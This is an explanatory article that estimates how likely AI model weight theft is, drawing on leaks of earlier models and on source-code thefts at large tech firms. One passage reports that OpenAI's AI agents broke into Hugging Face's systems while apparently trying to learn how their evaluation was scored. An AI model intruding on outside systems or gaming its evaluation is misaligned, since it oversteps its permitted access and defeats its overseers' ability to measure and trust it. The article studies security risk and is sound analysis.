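# Estimating the probability of AI model weight theft from past thefts of comparable assets

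## What is weight theft, and why estimate its probability from other thefts?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it acquires in training. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fixed plan of calculations, called its architecture, and a very long list of weights used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights on thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model without the company that built it. Weight theft means copying a proprietary model's weights, without permission, out of the control of its developer or of the companies the developer authorised to hold them. The thief may be an outsider or someone who works for one of these companies.

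Nobody has a long enough record of weight thefts to calculate how often they happen. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. Analysts therefore estimate the probability from thefts of similar assets, such as source code or weapons designs. Whether such an estimate is sound depends on what exactly they want to predict and how they choose the thefts for comparison.

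Model weights are worth stealing because using a stolen copy costs far less than training a model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to rebuild such a model would also need the training data and the many unpublished tricks that make training work. A thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which RAND thought a thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Models have changed since then, but training one still costs far more than running a stolen copy.

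The buyer of a stolen model may also be able to use it without the safeguards that paying customers face. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that safeguards in commercial AI systems, such as refusals to help with certain requests, often reside in the weights. Someone who has the file can try to train the refusals away, and no company monitors their requests. The same agenda warns that a hostile state could erase years of technological lead with one successful theft.

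Frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time, take up terabytes of storage, and RAND expected this to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Their size helps only modestly, because one terabyte crosses a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer that misses the transfer may never find out.

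### Which theft, from whom, and when

Forecasters who agree about the underlying risk can give very different probabilities of weight theft, depending on how they define the event. As an invented example, suppose that each of six developers has a 3% chance of having a model stolen in any given year, and that their risks are independent. The chance that at least one of the six has a model stolen is then about 17% within a year and about 60% within five years. If only one theft in four ever becomes public, the chance of a publicly known theft from one particular developer in one particular year is under 1%.

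Weight theft here means that someone takes, without permission, at least one complete copy of a frontier model's weights from a given developer in a given year, whether or not the public ever learns of it.

"A given developer" means one company, and copies on the servers of cloud firms that host its models count as its copies. "Frontier model" includes models the developer has not yet released, but excludes models whose weights it has published, since anyone can download those without stealing them. "Complete" excludes fragments, because a model missing a tenth of its weights may not work at all. Some forecasters would want to count the theft of half the files, which would be an alarming intrusion, but the thief couldn't run the model.

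The word "takes" excludes two things that people often lump in with theft. The first is the leak, in which someone with legitimate access releases the weights, or the owner publishes them by mistake. An employee who secretly copies the files for a competitor commits theft, while a licensed researcher who posts them on a public forum leaks them. This distinction affects the count, since RAND could point to one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, when there were no confirmed thefts. The second is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, an edition of a newsletter on AI policy, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science official Michael Kratsios both described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing" in July 2026.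 That may be a fair description, but an estimate that combined distillation with intrusion would not describe either accurately, because distillation doesn't copy the weights, the defences against it are different, and nobody knows how much of a model's ability it can carry over.

Weight theft here means theft by anyone. RAND sorts attackers into five grades, from amateurs to the most capable states, and a probability for criminals alone would be lower than one for all attackers. The definition also includes thefts that never become public. This is the right definition for anyone who cares about consequences, because a foreign intelligence service can do damage with a stolen model in secret. But it makes thefts hard to count, because the known cases are almost entirely ones that somebody detected and made public. The fraction of real thefts that are both detected and made public (the disclosure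 share, written *d*) must itself be estimated.

### Counting thefts: a small example

The statistical terms are easier to learn from an example about jewellers than from one about AI companies. Suppose a local insurer has tracked all 40 jewellery shops in a city for five years and recorded six burglaries. A forty-first jeweller is about to open and wants to know her risk.

The 40 shops are her *reference class*: a set of past cases similar enough to hers to estimate a frequency from. Six burglaries among 40 shops is a higher rate over five years than over fifty, so she also needs a unit of exposure. The usual unit is the *firm-year*, one firm observed for one year. Forty shops over five years make 200 firm-years, so six burglaries give a *base rate* of 0.03 per firm-year. She uses this as the first estimate of her own *annual theft rate*, written λ, which is the number of thefts to expect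 per firm-year.

A rate is not quite a probability, because a shop can suffer two burglaries in a year. If burglaries arrive independently and at a steady pace, the probability of at least one in a year is

1 − exp(−λ).

For λ = 0.03 this gives a probability of 2.96%, almost the same as the rate. For a firm that loses something twice a year on average, λ is 2 and the probability is 86%. A yearly rate can also be multiplied by the number of years. At 0.03 burglaries a year, the expected number over ten years is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is 26%.

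The jeweller should spread her belief about λ over a range of rates, with most of the weight near 0.03, some down at 0.01 and some up at 0.08, because six burglaries are few and her shop may differ from the others. This probability distribution, chosen before she looks at her own shop's record, is her *prior*. She can revise it once the shop has a record, but five years without a burglary would change it very little, because the chance of five clean years is 86% at a rate of 0.03 and still 67% at 0.08.

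The developers of frontier models are in her position. There are few of them, and they have held valuable weights for only a few years, so the absence of confirmed thefts would be unsurprising whether the risk was low or moderate. If thefts can stay hidden, that absence is even weaker evidence of low risk. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the prior, which has to come from evidence other than their own record.

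### Nothing in the data names the right class

Suppose the insurer's file has more detail. Half of the 40 shops are on the high street, and they had one burglary in 100 firm-years, a rate of 0.01. Ten shops have no night guard, and they had four burglaries in 50 firm-years, a rate of 0.08. The new shop is on the high street and has no guard. Only one existing shop fits both descriptions, and it had no burglaries in five firm-years. The rates of 0.01, 0.03, 0.08 and zero are all correct as frequencies, but they can't all be the jeweller's risk.

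Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that any person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its standard modern form in 1949, and recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice, but it soon becomes hard to apply. The high-street shops and the unguarded shops overlap, but neither group contains the other, so neither is the narrower class. Narrowing further leads to a class with five firm-years, and eventually to a class containing only the new shop, for which there are no statistics.

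In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argued that the problem affects people who treat a probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. It arises whenever the probability of something changes with how one classifies it, and he found variants of it in versions of each of the main rival interpretations, including the subjective one. The jeweller who offers only a personal estimate still has to decide whether to think of herself as unguarded or as well located.

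More computation doesn't remove the difficulty either. On one definition, the right class is one in which every subgroup has the same rate as the whole. But this condition applies to every possible way of dividing the data, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) explains that nobody can find such a class, or even verify one, with finite data and finite computation. Statistical methods can make a long run of predictions accurate on average, but they don't settle a single case, such as a theft from one named developer next year.

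### What forecasters do anyway

People who have to produce forecasts don't wait for the philosophy. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, separated two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand: this developer, its security team, its last audit. Distributional information, or base-rate data, concerns how similar cases turned out. They held that people lean heavily on the first kind even when it is thin, and they called the neglect of the second perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. (Base-rate data are not the same thing as a prior, they noted. The first term describes a kind of data, the second the order in which information arrives. Thefts from other industries become a prior when the analyst takes them in before the record of AI developers.)

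In their five-step remedy, the forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, judges how well such intuitions predict outcomes, and moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average, moving it further the less predictive the intuitions are. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when comparable books average 4,000. If he can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, his predictability score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If he has no predictive skill, he should forecast 4,000.

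The fourth step is hard to apply to weight theft. No expert has a track record of predicting which AI company will lose its weights, so nobody can measure how accurate such predictions are, and an expert who doubts her own skill has to stay close to the class average. Her estimate then depends almost entirely on the choice of class. Kahneman and Tversky knew that several classes usually fit and that choosing one involves a trade-off. A broad class gives the firmest statistics but may be too mixed to compare with the case, while a narrow class compares well but may not contain the kind of outcome that will occur. They also said that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

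The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg later turned the idea into a working tool for construction projects, called *reference class forecasting*. In Flyvbjerg (2006), *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the class must be broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable, and the forecaster then places the new project within the spread of past outcomes. For railways this was a large correction, since costs had overrun forecasts by 45% on average. In 2004 the British government adopted the method for appraising large transport schemes. The inspiration for the method was a school curriculum that Kahneman's team expected to finish in about two years. One member, asked about similar teams, recalled that some 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

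Many past railway and curriculum projects closely resemble the next one, but forecasts of weight theft face two problems that Flyvbjerg acknowledged. A suitable class of past cases is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and a forecast based on precedent can miss unprecedented outcomes.

Forecasting from similar past cases is also disputed. *Inside Outside View*, a forum summary of the debate, describes an experiment in which students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who gave a date without picturing anything expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. The economist Robin Hanson took results like these to mean that forecasts about the distant future should also start from a class of similar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that this would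 lead to "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's choice of class with a different one.

A company that wants to calm its investors about weight theft might cite the clean public record of AI developers, while a firm that sells security might cite thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges. Both have real data, but each still has to explain why its reference class is the relevant one. Yudkowsky's complaint seems right about anyone who picks a single class and treats the question as settled. It applies less to someone who names several classes before counting anything and publishes the result for each. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman similarly advised taking more than one class and thinking again if their statistics disagree.

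Four classes of asset are serious candidates for comparison with model weights. Earlier AI models are the closest match, but their history is short and the clearest cases in it are leaks. Source code at large technology firms is, like weights, a valuable file on a software company's network, though a thief usually can't use it as directly as a model. Weapons designs at defence contractors attract the attackers who worry AI developers most, the intelligence services of rival states, which have good reason to keep their thefts secret. Cryptocurrency differs from the other three in that whoever copies the secret key gets the entire value at once, and its thefts are hard to hide because the money moves on a public ledger.

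## Has the theft of model weights already happened?

Two careful sources seem to disagree about whether the weights of earlier AI models have been stolen. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and "arguably two". Nearly two years later, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft.

The two statements are consistent because RAND was counting leaks. Bengio and colleagues mention both theft and leakage as ways for a closed model's weights to escape, but their statement about past incidents covers only publicly confirmed thefts, so a secret theft would not make it false.

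RAND identifies its cases only by citing two news articles in a footnote. One is about Meta's language model LLaMA, and the other is about a model from the French company Mistral that circulated under the name Miqu. RAND doesn't say which case is the arguable one.

### The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. It sent the weights to outside researchers it approved case by case but did not release them publicly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. LLaMA was a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and on standard tests it matched or beat much larger systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers could apply from 24 February. A week later, someone posted a link to download the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

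In practice, Meta could not reverse the leak. It filed takedown requests against sites that hosted copies, but users were already adapting the model to run on ordinary hardware. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a computer scientist who ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook.

It is uncertain how the person who posted the link got the weights. If an approved researcher posted them, the case is plainly a leak. But a Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get round the approval process, and someone who lied to obtain the files would look more like a thief. Two US senators doubted the company's account for a different reason. In a June 2023 letter, they wrote that Meta's protections were so thin that it should have expected LLaMA to spread (the letter appears in Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal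 Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They also asked how many researchers had received the weights, which an analyst would want to know too, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold a copy.

The history of Miqu is clearer because its owner explained it. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unknown model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used the same instruction format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4 on one test. Within about three days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat quoted his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it.

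Mensch added that the copy was watermarked and quantised. Quantising a model stores its weights as shorter, less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper machines. The leaked copy was therefore complete but less exact than the original. He also called it an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly" to selected customers. Mistral had finished the main stage of training in September 2023, so the customers had held the files for four months at most.

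Miqu seems more likely to be the case RAND meant by "arguably". It was an older model built on weights that Meta had published, and GPT-4 was still ahead of it. LLaMA is also plausible, since Meta had kept little control over files that it sent to any researcher it approved. The choice doesn't affect an estimate of theft, because neither case involves a known intruder or an insider who took the files for a rival.

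Both cases became public immediately because the person with the files published them. Someone who wanted to use the weights quietly would not have done so. The known cases are therefore a poor sample of all cases, and the missing ones probably involve the most professional attackers.

### A probable theft at a small company

RAND's footnote leaves out an older case that looks more like a theft. NovelAI, owned by the small American company Anlatan, is a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022 a data breach exposed its source code, and the weights of its image model also leaked. In a complaint to Google that November, Anlatan objected to the distribution of leaked "checkpoint" files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. A Hugging Face forum post, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), quotes the complaint.

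The better evidence is a takedown notice that Anlatan (2022) sent to GitHub on 30 November. The company complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. It said the original code was in a private repository that the user was not authorised to access. It also listed 23 further copies of the user's repository, and swore under penalty of perjury that the information was accurate.

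This is strong evidence that Anlatan lost control of the weights without its consent, but weaker evidence about how. The notice concerns a person who republished the files, and that person may have downloaded them after somebody else broke in. Anlatan didn't describe the break-in, and had no reason to discuss its own failures in a copyright claim. Still, a breach on a known date, followed by a sworn statement about a private repository, is more consistent with intrusion than with carelessness by a customer or researcher.

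The NovelAI case may therefore be a real theft of weights. It need not contradict Bengio and colleagues, who were writing about general-purpose models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. NovelAI's model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose original weights anyone could download. The case shows that thieves can take weights from a company with few defences, but it is weak evidence of how often they could take them from Google.

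### Break-ins that did not reach the weights

Intruders have also broken into the systems of larger developers, though as far as anyone knows they did not take a model. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details about the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff at a meeting that April but made no public announcement, and the public learned of the breach only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. OpenAI might have treated a theft of weights differently, but the episode shows that a leading developer can keep an intrusion from the public for more than a year.

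KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a technical staff member at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had mistakenly left a credential in a code repository on GitHub. Anyone who found it could have sent questions to private models and read the answers. Some of these models were apparently built to work with internal data from Musk's other companies. This was a serious lapse, but the credential only opened an interface, which returns a model's answers and keeps the weights on the company's servers.

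In a similar case, an outside group used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the group had been using the model since its release and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment (Fortune, 2026). According to Gizmodo, an anonymous member said the group got in by combining that member's access as a worker at an Anthropic contractor with common internet research tools. David Lindner, a security executive whom Fortune interviewed, thought a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He meant access to the running model. Far fewer people should be able to copy its weights, and no weights are known to have been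 stolen.

OpenAI announced that one of its own models had caused the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). House Democrats complained in a letter, posted by the Office of Rep. Casar, that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days. Hugging Face stores a vast number of models, some of them private, so an attacker inside its systems might have had weights within reach. But the attack seems to have had another purpose. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. If an AI agent ever copies a developer's weights out without permission, that would count as theft, because the definition covers theft by anyone.

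Two further cases belong in the same group. OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) reports that a hacker exposed the source code and customer data of Suno, which makes a music generator. It is an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which has machine-written summaries. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems straight after their statement about theft.

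### What Congress has asked the companies

American politicians have started to ask developers whether anyone has tried to steal their models. On 30 April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking nine technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of notifying the US government when they detected a security threat.

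Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, went further five months later. In letters dated 30 September, he asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and asked what defences they had. Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, that few cases of stolen weights were known. That is slightly weaker than the "none" of Bengio and colleagues, and may include cases like LLaMA.

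None of the five companies immediately responded to Reuters. As of 4 December 2026, no reply to Khanna or newly confirmed theft seems to have become public. Full replies would be useful even if they listed only failed attempts, because the number of attempts would show how much of the absence of known thefts is due to good defences and how much to a lack of attackers. The replies could also reveal incidents the companies never announced, which would be direct evidence about the disclosure share.

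Congress has published one long document on Chinese AI since then, a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released on 20 November. None of its five headline findings mentions stolen weights. The third is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted" from American models. The committee also wrote a classified annex, so the public findings may not include everything it learned.

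### Why distillation is left out

The capabilities the committee calls "extracted" come from distillation (training on another model's answers). Despite its title, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, concerns Anthropic's allegation that Chinese firms used large networks of accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude model. RAND also defined its subject broadly, as the theft, copying or "mimicry" of weights.

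If distillation counted as theft, it would dominate the estimate. According to Alper, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases in which Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their own tools on the output of Western models. Suppose, for illustration, that each leading developer averaged one such campaign a year. Its probability of suffering at least one in a given year would then be 63%. That might be a fair figure for distillation, but a security team could not use it to judge how likely someone is to copy the weight files.

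Distillation events are also hard to count. A thousand accounts controlled by one company could be one campaign or a thousand violations, whereas a complete copy of the weights is either stolen or not. Every distillation request passes through the developer's own servers and leaves a record, while a careful intruder may leave none.

A government that worries about rivals catching up may reasonably not care whether they do so by distillation or by theft, and for that purpose it needs both probabilities. It should still estimate them separately. Distillation may even make theft less likely, since a company that can learn most of what it wants from a model's answers has less reason to risk breaking in for the weights.

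The table sorts the cases by what is known to have left the owner's control. It omits thefts and leaks of other AI secrets, such as the files that former Google engineer Linwei Ding took and the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code, because those cases belong with source code.

| Case | What got out | How | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and source code | Probably an intrusion | Probable theft |
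| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Someone posted files that Meta had given to approved researchers | Leak |
| Miqu, 2024 | Weights, at reduced precision | A customer's employee | Leak |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff discussions | A hacker | Access only |
| Microsoft email | Correspondence | An infiltration | Access only |
| xAI credential, 2025 | Ability to query private models | An employee's code repository | Access only |
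| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | A contractor's access | Access only |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No weights, as far as is known | OpenAI's AI agents | Access only |
| Suno, 2026 | Source code and customer data | A hacker | Access only |

### Eighteen firm-years without a known theft

No leading developer has had a confirmed theft of model weights, but how much that tells us depends on how long each has had weights to steal. The five firms that Khanna wrote to are a sensible starting list. Meta can be excluded because it published the weights of its leading models for most of the period, so nobody needed to steal them. For the other four, the count can start when each released its first major language model without publishing the weights. OpenAI did so with GPT-3 in June 2020, Google with PaLM in April 2022, Anthropic with Claude in March 2023 and xAI with Grok in November 2023.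 Up to 4 December 2026, this gives 6.5, 4.7, 3.7 and 3.1 years, or 18 firm-years in total.

Other totals are defensible. Counting only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and only from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, gives 11 firm-years. Adding Mistral, Cohere, Amazon and the Chinese companies that keep their best models private might bring the total to around 40, but many of those models are less attractive to a thief. The statement by Bengio and colleagues covers only the period up to December 2025, when the four developers had a combined total of about 14 firm-years. For the last four firm-years, the evidence is that no theft has been reported since then.

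If thefts occur at a steady rate λ, the probability of seeing none in N firm-years is exp(−λN). This probability falls as λ rises, reaching 5% when λN = 2.996, or about 3. So after N firm-years with no thefts, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/N, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

With N = 18, the limit is 0.17 thefts per firm-year, or a 15% chance of at least one theft in a year. At the usual confidence level, the clean record therefore rules out only rates above about one theft every six years for a typical leading developer. If the rate were one theft every ten years, there would still be about a 17% chance of a clean record.

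The rule of three gives an upper bound on the theft rate λ but no best estimate. Dividing zero thefts by 18 firm-years gives an estimate of zero, which is implausible. A common alternative is to use the *Jeffreys prior*, a starting distribution for λ that has density proportional to 1/√λ and represents a lack of prior information. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys chose its form so that conclusions don't depend on the scale of measurement. An analyst therefore reaches the same answer using either the rate of thefts or the average time between them.

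After k thefts in N firm-years, the Jeffreys prior turns into a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, with mean

(k + ½) / N.

This in effect adds half a theft to the record. With no thefts in 18 firm-years, the mean rate is 0.028 thefts per firm-year, and the probability of a theft from a given developer in the next year, averaged over the distribution of rates, is 1 − √(18/19), or 2.7%. The 5th percentile of the rate is 0.0001 and the 95th is 0.11, nearly a thousand times as high.

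Even the choice of an "uninformative" prior matters with so little data. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely effectively adds one theft to the data instead of half a theft. With this prior, the mean would double to 0.056, and the 95th percentile would match the rule-of-three bound. Neither this prior nor the half-theft one uses any knowledge of how often thieves take comparable assets.

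These figures all assume that the public would have heard about every theft. If the disclosure share *d* is below 1, publicly known thefts arrive at the rate *d*λ, and N firm-years without a publicly known theft provide only as much evidence as *d*N firm-years with full disclosure. The table applies this adjustment to the 18 firm-years.

| Disclosure share *d* | Effective firm-years | Rule of three: upper limit on λ | Jeffreys: mean λ | Jeffreys: chance of a theft next year |
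|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.28 | 20% |

If one theft in ten becomes public, the record is compatible with each developer losing its weights more than once a year. The figures in the bottom rows are high because the data barely constrain the estimate there, and they are not evidence that thefts are happening. The chance of a theft that becomes *public* is 2.7% in every row because *d* cancels out. A lower *d* raises the estimated number of thefts and reduces the share that become public by the same factor. Prediction markets can only settle on public thefts, so their prices correspond to this smaller probability.

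The nine cases don't determine *d*, but they suggest that disclosure can be slow, which has a similar effect. OpenAI's forum breach became public 15 months after the company told its staff. If a stolen model took as long to come to light, the last 15 months of each developer's record would not yet show whether a theft had occurred. Excluding those months would remove five of the 18 firm-years and raise the Jeffreys mean from 0.028 to 0.038.

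The classification of the old cases matters at least as much. If an analyst counted LLaMA and Miqu as thefts, and added about three firm-years for the periods in which Meta and Mistral held the relevant kind of model, there would be two thefts in 21 firm-years. The Jeffreys mean would then be 0.12, more than four times as high.

Counting the NovelAI theft could lower the estimate. It is fair to include NovelAI only in a wider class with the many other small companies that have proprietary models, most of which have no known theft. If there were 50 such companies with four years of history each, one theft in 200 firm-years would give a mean of 0.0075, which is below the estimate without NovelAI. The estimate would rise only if the wider class had fewer than 54 firm-years in total. Nobody has published a list of these companies, so the size of the class is a guess.

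## How often is source code stolen from large technology firms?

Eighteen firm-years without a known theft are compatible with a wide range of theft rates, so the estimate needs a reference class that includes some thefts. Thieves have taken source code from several of the largest technology firms. These firms have kept their code private for decades on the same kind of network that now holds model weights, and some of them now build frontier models.

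### What Lapsus$ took

Lapsus$, a small and reckless gang, carried out some of the best-known thefts. In April 2022 it had eight to ten known members, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. Much of what the public knows about its methods comes from *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to study major security failures.

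The gang rarely needed advanced technical skills. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), which obtained a week of its private chats, members often first got into a company by buying access to compromised computers on criminal markets. Microsoft (2022), which was already tracking the gang when the gang attacked it, reports that members paid employees for their passwords and called help desks to get credentials reset. They also sent employees repeated login prompts, hoping someone would eventually approve one. They used SIM swapping as well, moving a victim's phone number to a phone they controlled so that they received the victim's login codes.

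In February 2022 the gang broke into the chip designer Nvidia. Prosecutors at a London trial said it had taken over two contractors' accounts, according to The Star's *Two teens accused of masterminding hacks on 'Grand Theft Auto' and Uber* (2023). The gang then threatened to publish Nvidia's data unless the company paid. The Board also recorded that the gang demanded Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its products. In August 2023 the jury found against both defendants. One was unfit to stand trial, so in his case the jury decided only whether he had done what prosecutors alleged.

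Samsung and Microsoft followed in March. According to SiliconANGLE's *Source code stolen in Samsung data breach* (2022), the gang claimed to have the code that starts up Samsung's phones and the algorithms that recognise their owners. The gang got into Microsoft through a single account and boasted about it publicly while the operation was still running. Microsoft's security team was already investigating the account, and the boast prompted it to cut the gang off sooner.

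| Firm | How the gang got in | What the gang claimed or published | What the firm confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Two contractors' accounts, according to prosecutors | 1 TB claimed, about 150 GB published | Loss of employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" |
| Samsung | Not disclosed | 190 GB | Breach involving "some source code" for Galaxy devices |
| Microsoft | One account | 37 GB from more than 250 projects | Compromise of one account with limited access |

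The Nvidia statement comes from Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, and the Samsung statement from Dark Reading's *Samsung Source Code Compromised in Hack* (2022).

The firms' statements are vaguer than the gang's claims. Microsoft repeated the gang's claim to have taken code but neither confirmed nor denied it. The Board lists 37 GB of source code as stolen and identifies the victim as Microsoft in a footnote. But the Board warned that its list combined press reports, attackers' claims and victims' disclosures, so the entry isn't an independent finding.

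The Board concluded that common login protections were inadequate, particularly codes sent by text message. It found that low-skill attacks costing a few thousand dollars could succeed "even against well-defended organizations". This is worrying for AI developers, who have to plan for attackers far more capable than teenagers. But the gang failed at some of its targets. The Board found that firms with mature, layered defences held up best, and that logins using hardware keys were the most resistant.

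The Board's findings are not a sound basis for estimating how often source code is stolen. The Board approached a selection of organisations that had already disclosed an attack, and some refused to take part. Nobody counted the firms that Lapsus$ never tried to break into.

### The state thieves

Intelligence services also steal source code, and they don't publish it. In January 2010 Google announced that it had lost intellectual property in an attack from China, which it had detected the previous month. The *New York Times* later reported that the stolen material included code for the system that managed users' passwords. Google said the attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Only a few of those companies, including Adobe, disclosed that they had been attacked.

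Microsoft's 2020 breach is a good reason to check for later statements before classifying a case. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds, which Microsoft and thousands of other organisations had installed. On 31 December Microsoft disclosed that the intruders had used an internal account to view source code. In February 2021 it added that they had also downloaded some code, covering small parts of its Azure, Intune and Exchange products, so the case counts as a partial theft.

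The same Russian service broke into Microsoft again in late 2023. It tried common passwords on many accounts until it got into one on an old test system that had no second login check. In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the intruders had used information from stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories. Microsoft did not report that they copied any code, but it may not have known whether they did.

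F5, an American company whose equipment manages network traffic for large organisations, had a worse loss in 2025. An intruder working for a state had long-term access to the system where F5 developed its main product, BIG-IP, and downloaded some of the source code, along with notes on security flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August and announced it on 15 October, after the US Justice Department had allowed it to delay the announcement.

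### An insider at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his work gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where the company trains its AI models. For about a year from May 2022, he uploaded files from Google's network to his personal cloud account. According to the indictment, he pasted the files' contents into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

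The files Ding stole covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company that proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and the need to "replicate and upgrade it".

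A San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, and he is appealing. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities in his business network, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

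Ding made his first uploads in May 2022. According to the indictment, Google found them only at the end of December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself at a conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The indictment became public in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload. Google might never have investigated if Ding had been more discreet about his company.

### Leaks by error

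Firms also release source code by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic published a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the program's source code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and denied that there had been a security breach. The exposed code was for the program that runs on customers' computers and did not include model weights.

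Other leaks come from partners and employees. In 2022, startup code for some Intel processors appeared online, and Intel said that a third party seemed to have leaked it. The iPhone's startup code appeared on GitHub in 2018. The technology site *Motherboard* reported that a junior Apple employee had taken the code and shared it with friends, but Apple confirmed only that old code seemed to have leaked. These cases resemble LLaMA and Miqu and should be excluded from a count of thefts for the same reason.

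### A rule for counting

A list of famous cases can't produce a rate, because it omits the firms where nothing happened. An analyst who wants a rate has to choose the firms without looking at which of them lost something. The count here follows this rule:

- The panel is the ten technology firms with the highest market value at the start of 2015.
- The period runs from 1 January 2015 to 4 December 2026. A theft belongs to the date when the thief copied the files, even if the news came later.
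- A theft means that an intruder or insider copied the firm's source code, or internal design files for its software or computing systems, from its own network without permission.
- The firm, a government or a court must have confirmed the copying.
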